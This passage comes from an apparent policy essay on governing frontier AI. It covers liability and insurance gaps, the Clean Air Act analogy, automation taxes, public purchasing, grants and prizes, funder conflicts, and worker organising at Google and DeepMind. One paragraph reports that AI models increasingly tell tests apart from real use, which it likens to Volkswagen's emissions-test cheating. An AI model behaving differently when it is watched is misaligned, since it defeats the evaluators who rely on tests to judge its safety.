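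In a further calculation, Baker assumes that each $20 million spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by 90%. The company would stop after spending $13.3 million, when another dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar. The best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The additional $21.9 million would reduce expected damage from about $109 million to less than $9 million.

The figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the worst possible damage exceeds what the company can lose. The gap is larger for a poorer developer, which has less to lose in the same disaster. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion would narrow the gap in Ball's example but not close it.

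The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for this uncollectable part in advance, while they are still solvent, through extra damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a court found that one in 10,000 incidents like the Hugging Face attack would cause $5 trillion of damage. On Baker's numbers, the court would add $460 million to the damages for each incident that did little harm.

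But the court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and two honest experts might differ by a factor of a hundred. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's actual loss, so legislators would probably have to change the law first.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require frontier AI developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model. Most countries require drivers to have it because few drivers could pay for a death they caused. A developer would have to pay the premium before any harm occurred, whereas a lawsuit would come only after a catastrophe. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more if it was poor.

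The premium would be hard to set. If Ball's attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a fair premium for full cover would be $500 million a year, before the insurer's costs. If the chance might be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the fair premium could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 million. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one.

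Insurers couldn't pay for the damage either. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than $1 trillion of capital, so the limit on any policy would have to be far below $5 trillion. Anthropic could already pay more from its own reserves than most conceivable policies would. Compulsory insurance would give a developer like this an outside inspector but little extra ability to pay. It would make more difference for a small company with a dangerous model.

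Ordinary AI failures can also be hard to insure, because one fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from standard business policies.

The American nuclear industry combines private insurance with a shared fund. Each plant's owner buys about $500 million of cover. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar fund for AI would make Google pay for some of OpenAI's mistakes, so Google might want OpenAI's tests to be good. But the nuclear scheme limits the industry's liability to that total, so victims and taxpayers bear the cost of any further damage unless Congress finds more money.

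### How a law cleaned up the car

If neither lawsuits nor insurance can cover the worst harms, a government has to prevent them. A rule can force an industry to invent something it had little reason to sell, as rules on car exhaust did. In the 1960s, cleaner cars would have been hard to sell because the buyer would have paid for equipment that mostly benefited other people in the city.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by 90% by 1975. They didn't yet have a practical way to do it, and General Motors warned that production might stop. But a carmaker couldn't legally sell a model without a certificate that it met the standard. Selling without one carried a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

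Most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, which turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases. The government postponed the full standards several times, so the industry didn't meet them until around 1981. New cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

The law covered imported cars too, so a company that cleaned up its engines didn't lose sales to a foreign rival that hadn't. Above all, inspectors could measure exhaust with a machine. An AI law could use the same approach for things inspectors can measure, such as how often a model helps someone posing as a criminal, or whether agents under test can reach the internet, but nobody has a reliable way to detect a hidden tendency to deceive.

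Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that turned up the pollution controls when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models, too, increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour, but an AI model can learn it without anyone intending it to.

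### Slow laws, large companies and friendly regulators

Critics of regulation say that AI changes too fast for it. The Hugging Face attack supports them, because SB 53's definition of an incident didn't cover the attack, the most notorious incident, even though the law was less than a year old. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, but its audits start almost 18 months later, which is about as long as the entire race to superhuman AI takes in Gan's model.

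*Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that a government that acts early may lock in useless rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave the public unprotected. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that governments should start with compulsory transparency because technical rules go out of date too quickly. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure first, but it only weakly supports requiring nothing more, because some technical rules would last. For example, a rule that agents must not reach the open internet while practising cyberattacks would not go out of date with the next model.

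Regulation may also protect large companies from new competitors. A frontier developer could easily afford an audit that might bankrupt a start-up. The three states avoid most of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties, though California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Licensing would be harder on newcomers, who would have to pay their staff while waiting for permission to sell anything. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises safety spending, but a strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

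With fewer competitors, prices would rise and the remaining developers would gain power. The danger might not increase, however, because in Gan's model the risk of catastrophe falls when fewer developers race.

The best-supported objection is that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. New York dropped an audit requirement after industry opposition, according to X-Risk Daily. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that critics said offered developers near-total protection from liability in return for minimal transparency. It later switched its support to SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, so companies don't oppose every rule. They may prefer one that also binds their competitors.

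Capture can continue after a law passes. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Greenfield and Partnoy note that some critics blamed a "self-regulation problem", in which a company under competitive pressure rushed the design and avoided the usual lengthy certification. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, partly because they understood the aircraft best. AI regulators face a similar shortage of independent experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI and a third for the California agency that receives incident reports.

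Illinois's audits could have the same weakness. The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the developer and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again next year.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative to letting factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Some factories kept the existing system. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. Illinois has until January 2028 to adopt something similar, though its legislature would first have to stop AI developers from choosing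 their own auditors.

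## Taxes, purchasing and alternative funding

Regulators and courts mostly punish developers for doing something wrong, but governments and donors can also change what is worth inventing. Governments can tax some uses of AI and buy systems for others, and both governments and donors can pay for research that no investor would fund.

### Why research follows profit and past research

The theory of directed technical change explains how prices, policy and past research determine which kinds of technology people invent. Suppose a carmaker can put its engineers to work on electric cars or petrol cars. In a simplified version of the theory, it compares the rewards like this:

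R_e / R_p = (M_e / M_p) × (K_e / K_p)

R is the reward for research on each kind of car, M is how much the market pays for an improvement, and K is what engineers already know. Knowledge matters because engineers build on earlier work and because the better technology usually has more customers.

Suppose the carmaker has 100 units of knowledge about petrol cars and 20 about electric ones, and the market pays equally for improvements to both. The ratio of electric to petrol research returns is 0.2, so petrol research pays five times as well and the gap keeps growing. A subsidy that made electric improvements six times as valuable would raise the ratio to 1.2, and the engineers would switch to electric research.

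If knowledge grows by 20% a year in whichever field the engineers work in, electric cars catch up after nine years. The government can then end the subsidy, and the engineers will carry on with electric cars because they now know more about them than about petrol cars. If it ends the subsidy after five years, knowledge about electric cars has only reached about 50, the ratio drops to 0.5, and the engineers go back to petrol. A temporary policy can therefore have permanent effects, but only if it lasts long enough.

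### Fuel prices and clean cars

The best evidence that prices redirect invention comes from cars. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, counted patents for "clean" cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and for "dirty" combustion engines. They included only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which leaves out most trivial ideas. The sample covers 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005.

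Fuel prices often rise everywhere at once, so a simple comparison over time could confuse their effect with that of other changes, such as better batteries. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on the countries where it had sought patents before 1986. When Germany raised its fuel tax, the calculated price rose more for a company that expected to sell mainly in Germany than for one that expected to sell mainly in America.

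Leaving out other influences, their main estimates amount to two formulas:

clean patents are proportional to F^0.97 × C^0.31 × D^0.14

dirty patents are proportional to F^−0.57 × D^0.56

F is the fuel price including tax, while C and D are the company's stocks of earlier clean and dirty patents. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in new patents when that quantity rises by 1%. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A company with a 10% larger stock of earlier dirty patents filed nearly 6% more new dirty patents, but only about 1% more clean ones.

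Aghion and colleagues then simulated what would happen if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, and found that clean knowledge would overtake dirty knowledge only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices would bring that forward to 2020. Past research slows the switch to clean cars at first, but once companies have switched, it helps keep them from switching back.

The result for clean patents is less reliable than it looks. When Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1991 to 2005, they no longer found an increase in clean patents with two of their three statistical methods. They also found no effect from government research subsidies, which surprised them.

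Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied a later period, 2000 to 2016, and separated fuel taxes from the rest of the fuel price. Taxes seemed to encourage clean patents, but the rest of the price didn't. Emission standards were the most reliable influence. Governments announced them years in advance and made them much stricter around 2010. The standards had the strongest effect on electric and hydrogen cars, the inventions furthest from existing engines. One likely reason is that a carmaker planning a decade of research can rely on a published standard more than on the price of oil.

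Customers can also redirect research. A later paper by Aghion and others found that, among 8,562 car-industry firms, those exposed to greener public attitudes were more likely to invent clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Tsoy's travel agencies similarly invested more in safety under competition because customers cared about the result.

### What would play the part of fuel?

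A fuel tax steers car research because only one kind of car burns fuel. AI has no obvious input that only one kind uses. The same chips can train an assistant that helps a doctor and one that replaces her, so a tax on chips makes both more expensive. A government that wants to steer AI has to base the tax or reward on something that distinguishes the two, such as how many people an employer dismisses.

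The theory fits a clinic's choice between two assistants fairly well, because a clinic that buys one may not need the other. It fits safety less well, because developers use safety methods together with powerful models and may sell more of those models as a result, whereas electric cars compete with petrol cars. Ten years of subsidies for safety research would leave useful knowledge behind, but they wouldn't make dangerous research unprofitable the way good electric cars can make petrol engines unprofitable.

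### AI that complements workers

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, has argued for years that companies put too much effort into automation. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They imagine two tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. The other advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run, handles the paperwork and sets practice problems. Both might get the plane back in the air sooner, but the first would make the mechanic's training worthless.

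A much simpler real example comes from China, where food-delivery workers often have to phone customers, which is difficult for those with impaired hearing. One delivery platform added a chatbot that converted between text and speech. Before that, hearing-impaired workers had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience, and the tool closed the gap.

Companies might not want such tools even if they make workers more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons, and the most convincing is about bargaining power. Suppose an experienced worker earns $80,000 a year because the company can't do without her, although her next-best job would pay $60,000. A machine that does the same work for $70,000 a year saves the company $10,000. But the machine uses $70,000 of resources to free a worker whose labour is worth only $60,000 elsewhere, so society is $10,000 worse off.

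They also blame developers' business models, which are built around selling automation, and a belief in the field that machines should eventually outperform people at everything. They don't estimate how much AI investment goes to automation, and they admit that their evidence is anecdotal.

Their latest list has nine proposals:

- use public spending on health care and education to encourage pro-worker AI
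- hire AI experts in government
- direct research grants to tools that work well with people
- award some public money through competitions
- tax labour and equipment equally
- enforce antitrust law
- give workers a say in how employers use AI
- protect workers and creators whose expertise companies use as training data
- relax professional licensing, so that a nurse with a good AI tool can do more of a doctor's work

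Several of these measures would help little if AI became better than people at nearly everything. A new kind of task creates jobs only if employers still prefer a person to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues think that such AI is a long way off and that most expert work is too delicate to hand over to machines. Their argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable.

### Can anyone tell helping from replacing?

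The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can predict which technologies will turn out to be pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues see both benefits and harms in tools that let less-qualified people do expert work, because experts may lose income when more people can do their work. Gans points out that universal education had the same effect on the few who could already read, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. Even the AI teaching assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend might let schools hire more teachers or let less-qualified people replace them.

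The objection is strong against any plan in which officials approve AI products as pro-worker before anyone has used them. A hospital could buy an approved diagnostic assistant and then dismiss half its doctors, as the managers did in Schneier and Sanders's example. The objection is weaker against a policy that pays for results, such as a tax credit for each employee a company trains who still has a job a year later.

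Gans also thinks Acemoglu and colleagues haven't clearly identified what the market gets wrong. The $70,000 machine is one answer, though it supports leaving some well-paid jobs unautomated more than it supports subsidising a category of AI. Another comes from Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, whose model of an automation "arms race" Santens (2026) describes in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*. A company that dismisses workers saves all of their wages but bears only a small part of the fall in sales when they spend less. If it received one of every hundred dollars they spent, other companies would bear 99% of the lost sales. Each company may therefore automate even though they would all do better if they all held back. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation.

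Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) reports that The Economist condemned Acemoglu's work. Jacobin's own criticism is that his proposals are too vague.

### Taxing people and software equally

Taxing labour, software and equipment equally avoids the need to classify AI products. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000. It fell partly because companies can now deduct the full price of equipment in the year they buy it instead of over several years.

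In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that taxing labour at 18.2% and capital at 26.7% would make households best off while raising the same revenue. These rates would raise employment by about 4%. If Congress wouldn't go that far, they would add a tax of about 10% on automation, which would raise employment by 1.1%.

Under the automation tax, a company would replace a worker only if the machine cut the cost of the task by more than about 10%. A supermarket would no longer install a self-checkout machine that saves 5%, but a company that could use AI to do a $50,000 job for $5,000 would still do so and pay the tax. The tax therefore discourages automation that saves little, and it protects fewer jobs as AI becomes cheaper and more capable.

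ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, disputes both how the tax rates were calculated and the remedy, and warns that taxing machinery more would significantly reduce wage growth. The Tax Foundation says the self-checkout example ignores what cashiers can do once freed from the tills. These are reasonable objections to a high tax on all equipment, since a nurse's scanner and a builder's crane also count as capital. They are weaker objections to lowering the tax on labour. MIT Stone Center estimates that this would have created jobs at a cost of under $46,000 each in lost revenue, compared with $162,000 for the cuts in capital taxes since 2000.

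Equal taxation would also affect many employers' use of AI only indirectly, because they rent it by subscription and can already deduct the fee immediately, as they do wages. Slower deductions for equipment would raise the cost of building data centres, and developers would pass some of that on to customers. The rules have also changed too often for anyone to plan around them. The first-year deduction rose from 50% to 100% in 2017, began to shrink after 2023, and returned to 100% in 2025 with no expiry date, though Congress could change it again.

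The economist Raghuram Rajan proposes taxing AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), he notes that American employers pay social security contributions for each worker but none for AI. His tax would apply to tokens, the word fragments that developers often charge for, and would start low and rise as experience with it grew. Companies would also get a credit for training workers. They could use a third of it in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another firm.

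The credit rewards an outcome that officials can check. The token tax is cruder because it charges the same rate for AI that takes a doctor's notes as for AI that replaces the doctor. A developer that uses one model to check another's work for dangerous behaviour would also pay the tax twice, unless the law exempted the checking. Rajan acknowledges that payments to foreign AI providers would be harder to track.

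### Levies and caps on computing

Computing power is easier to measure than automation, so several proposals would tax or limit it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses one such proposal, a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would pay about $456 million, roughly half a percent of what OpenAI now spends in a year. The tax might cover some of the cost of the pollution, but it would hardly change which models a developer trains.

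Bornstein and Bedi prefer tradable allowances. Under the simplest scheme, each company receives

A = γ × H

where H is how much computing it used in the past and γ is a fraction that falls over time. If γ is 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90 and one that used 20 gets 18. A company that needs less can sell what it has left. The scheme puts a firm limit on the total, but it gives the most to whoever used the most before.

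Most existing carbon markets use a different rule, called benchmarking. A company's allowance depends on its output and on how much pollution an efficient producer would cause per unit. This rewards efficiency and gives companies less reason to move abroad. But total allowances can keep rising as long as output does, so an AI version wouldn't limit how much computing developers use.

Bornstein and Bedi want cheaper, cleaner AI that universities and small companies can afford to work on. A government worried about catastrophe should be more cautious about rewarding efficiency. In their example, American limits on chip exports pushed China's DeepSeek to get strong results with less computing. A cap could likewise lead developers to find cheaper training methods sooner, which would let more of them build dangerous models. A low enough cap on the largest training runs would still slow the race,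 though the regulator would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

The survey's most interesting idea for safety is a deposit. A developer would pay it before training a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. The state would already hold the money, so it could collect up to the size of the deposit even if the developer went bankrupt. But the developer would have a strong reason to hide problems. California already accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its incidents quiet, and a deposit would have made each disclosure more expensive.

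### Buying safer AI

In 2023, government programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion Americans spent on health care, and public money covered 92% of school spending, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Buyers this large can change a market quickly. After Congress began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records in 2009, and penalising those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

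Acemoglu and colleagues want to use public purchasing to help nurses and teachers, but public buyers could also pay for safety. The US government did this in the mid-1980s, when it ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags at a time when hardly any cars were sold with them. The order gave Ford a guaranteed market and gave the public some evidence that airbags worked, years before Congress made them compulsory. Medicare could similarly require developers to let outside experts test their models before it pays for AI-assisted diagnosis.

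Such a condition should cover the whole company. Otherwise a developer could sell a carefully tested model to hospitals and an untested one to everyone else. The buyer can enforce the contract by withholding payment. Because every bidder faces the same terms, a developer doesn't lose the sale by being careful.

Direct contracts have given the government little leverage over AI developers so far. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about one day's revenue for Anthropic at its latest rate. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year, which leaves agencies in a weak position to ask for six months of extra testing.

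A government may want fewer restrictions on AI, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Public purchasing promotes whatever the current administration wants, and the next administration can change the conditions when the contracts expire.

### Money that seeks no return

Grants can pay for work that nobody could sell, such as a safety method that every developer may copy. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million by early 2026. The project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in 2025.

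Nonprofit laboratories go further and choose what to build. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, started LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million in donations. LawZero is working on an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Such an AI could check whether another system's planned actions are dangerous. Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, received $152 million over five years to build open models for science. About half came from the US government and half from Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people train models.

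The OpenAI Foundation has far more to give. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, without a deadline, to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Its first large programme was a $50 million fund for community organisations, few of which work on controlling AI. The Anthropic founders' pledge could produce similar sums, since $8 billion of every $10 billion in their shares would go to charity, but they haven't promised to spend the money on AI safety.

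OpenAI's running costs, about $84 billion a year without stock-based pay, give a sense of scale.

| Money | Amount | How long it would run OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LawZero's starting donations | about $30 million | 3 hours |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 4 hours |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40 million | 4 hours |
| Ai2's grant for open science models | $152 million | 16 hours |
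| OpenAI Foundation's commitment | $25 billion | 3.5 months |

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Most of OpenAI's money goes on training and running models, whereas a mathematician who studies how to verify an AI system's behaviour may need only a salary. A grant of a few million dollars can't pay for experiments on the largest models, however. LawZero can have an effect without matching OpenAI's spending, but only if OpenAI or a regulator adopts what it discovers.

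### Prizes and advance commitments

Unlike a grant, a prize pays for results rather than effort. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs. The top three teams shared $8.5 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems.

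An advance purchase commitment goes further by paying for use. The best-known example concerned pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Vaccine makers had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries. They also feared that after they built the factories, the countries and charities buying the vaccine would insist on a price that barely covered the cost of each dose.

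In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation signed a commitment worth $1.5 billion. It worked like this:

1. The funders described the vaccine they wanted, and independent experts judged whether a product qualified.
2. A company promised to supply a number of doses a year for ten years. The target for all companies together was 200 million a year.
3. The company could draw a matching share of the fund. One that promised 30 million doses, or 15% of the target, could draw $225 million.
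4. It received $7 a dose until its share ran out, half of it from the fund, and at most $3.50 after that.

Such a company would sell about 64 million doses at the higher price and 236 million at the lower one, for an average of $4.25 a dose. If nobody wanted the vaccine, the fund would pay nothing.

By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who had helped design the commitment, cited an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They also found that the vaccine spread through poor countries about five years faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the commitment caused the faster spread. The companies had nearly finished developing their products, so the money mostly paid for factories. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières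 complained that two very profitable companies, Pfizer and GSK, received most of the subsidy.

The commitment solved the same problem that kept the AI provider in Tsoy's model from spending $1 million on safety training that would have saved ten travel agencies $150,000 each. If the agencies had jointly promised $1.1 million for a model that passed an agreed test, the provider would have gained $100,000 and each agency $40,000.

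Governments could do the same for tools that frontier developers need but won't pay to invent. They might promise $1 billion for a method that catches 95% of the deceptive behaviours that an independent team has hidden in test models, and pay it out as developers adopt the method. Success is harder to test than it is for a vaccine, which either produces enough antibodies or doesn't, because a method that finds planted deception might miss the kind that a model learns by itself. Until researchers have a test they trust, grants are a better way to fund this work, and commitments suit narrower problems such as containing agents during cyberattack tests.

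### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who got rich from AI or may soon do so. At the valuation OpenAI has been seeking, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company would be worth $325 billion. Suppose the foundation gave $100 million to researchers who then found a danger serious enough for regulators to delay OpenAI's next model, and the company's value fell by 5%. The foundation's stake would lose about $16 billion, more than 160 times the grant, while a donor without AI shares would be out only the $100 million.

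Most safety research doesn't create this conflict. A method that makes models more reliable probably raises the value of AI companies, so their owners have a financial reason to fund it. The conflict arises when research produces evidence that a particular company's models are dangerous, or when it concerns strict liability, limits on training or alternatives to the company's products.

Tobacco research shows the risk of relying on an industry's money. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that found no harm, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. But the Rockefeller Family Fund, whose fortune came from Standard Oil, helped pay for a journalistic investigation into what Exxon, one of Standard Oil's successors, had known about climate change. The fund, which by then no longer depended on a single oil company, announced in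 2016 that it would sell its fossil-fuel investments.

AI also has at least one counterexample, a shareholder who has supported work that threatens his shares. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and two years later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He was also an early donor to LawZero. But one wealthy man's choices are weak evidence of what a foundation with hundreds of grantees will do.

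A funder's personal ties to an AI company can matter as much as its shares in one. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic and has moved much of his stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A researcher who depends on such a funder might hesitate to criticise Anthropic even if nobody asked them not to.

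Donors can reduce the conflict by letting an independent panel choose the grants, or by selling their AI shares and investing in something else. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could both sell without giving up control, because their power to choose directors depends little on how many shares they keep. But selling would take years, because the foundation's stake alone is worth four times what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Meanwhile, the foundation's grant budget would remain tied to the success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

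## Worker organising inside and outside AI companies

Governments and donors can pay for safer AI, while workers can refuse to build or use AI they consider harmful. Refusing puts pressure on an employer only if the employer can't easily replace those workers or automate their work.

| Group | What they can withhold | How easily employers can replace them | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
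| Researchers and engineers at AI developers | Ideas, checking, work on the next model | Hard for top researchers, easier for programmers | What developers build and whom they sell it to |
| Workers whose employers adopt AI | Their labour and their cooperation with new tools | Varies, and gets easier as AI improves | How employers use AI |
| Contractors who label data and moderate content | Labelling and moderation | Easily, often by moving the work abroad | Mostly their own pay and conditions |

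AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which weakens the bargaining power of engineers whose main job was writing it. People still have to choose the experiments, check the AI's work and notice when a model behaves oddly. If those people went on strike, work on the next model would suffer before revenue did, because existing chatbots could probably keep answering customers for weeks.

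### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

The best-known victory of this kind came in 2018, when Google's staff opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April and dozens resigned in May, though TechForge (2019) put the resignations at a dozen or more. Google let the contract lapse. In June it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

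Giving way cost Google little. According to emails that journalists obtained at the time, the contract was worth about $15 million a year and might grow to $250 million. Even the higher figure was less than 0.2% of what Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that year.

Google's staff changed what their own company built, but the Pentagon found another supplier, the data company Palantir. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

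Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance lasted six years and eight months. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported its removal in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google justified its new principles by citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI, without mentioning the pledge it had dropped. Google had written the pledge and could delete it, and no outsider could have enforced it.

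In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), and management replied that it "proudly" worked with the military. The 2018 petition drew roughly 4,000 signatures from a workforce about half the size, so the share of staff who signed in 2026 was around an eighth of the 2018 level.

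Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, gave the reporter two reasons for the weaker response. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise. Some staff hadn't heard of the letter. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

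Employees tried to address this problem of competition. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their request that Google and OpenAI "put aside their differences" and together refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. If every capable developer had refused, the Pentagon couldn't have turned to another, as it did after Maven. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures, but both companies signed contracts anyway.

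The protest may still have improved OpenAI's terms. Some employees dissented, some customers boycotted the company, and its head of hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Sam Altman then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract, which also obliges Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the government's way.

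In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees petitioned the company to guarantee severance pay and to offer voluntary departures before any layoffs, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). That is over four times as many as had signed against the Pentagon deal.

### A union at Google DeepMind

Unlike a petition, a legally recognised union can require an employer to negotiate. In May 2026, London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, asked for recognition of two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted the company to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let each employee refuse a project on moral grounds. The CWU said 98% had voted in favour, but Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that only the union's existing members at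 DeepMind took part.

Google declined to bargain voluntarily over "pay, hours and holiday" and offered mediated talks instead, according to its statement in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 people would be eligible, or 1,200 by the organisers' count, and staff expect to vote within months.

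Under British law, a union that wins recognition this way can make the employer negotiate only over pay, hours and holiday, unless the employer agrees to go further. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google is already arguing this. The law also protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as working conditions or who does which work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might be protected, but one to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably wouldn't be.

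A right to refuse a task would ease an employee's conscience more than it would restrain Google, because a manager could give the task to someone else, perhaps in California. It would affect what Google builds only if so many specialists refused that nobody suitable was left to do the work.

That may be possible in a field this small. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and hasn't laid anyone off in years. They want to unionise before the company can claim that AI does their jobs too. The CWU's plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Recruiting has also become easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces and that Google has let a third union, Prospect, into its offices.

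In the United States, only 3.7% of computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, and employers can generally refuse to bargain over what they make and whom they sell it to.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he reached 100 million people within two days. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

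Two of Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. The race models predict that he would keep building if he expects rivals to go ahead without him.

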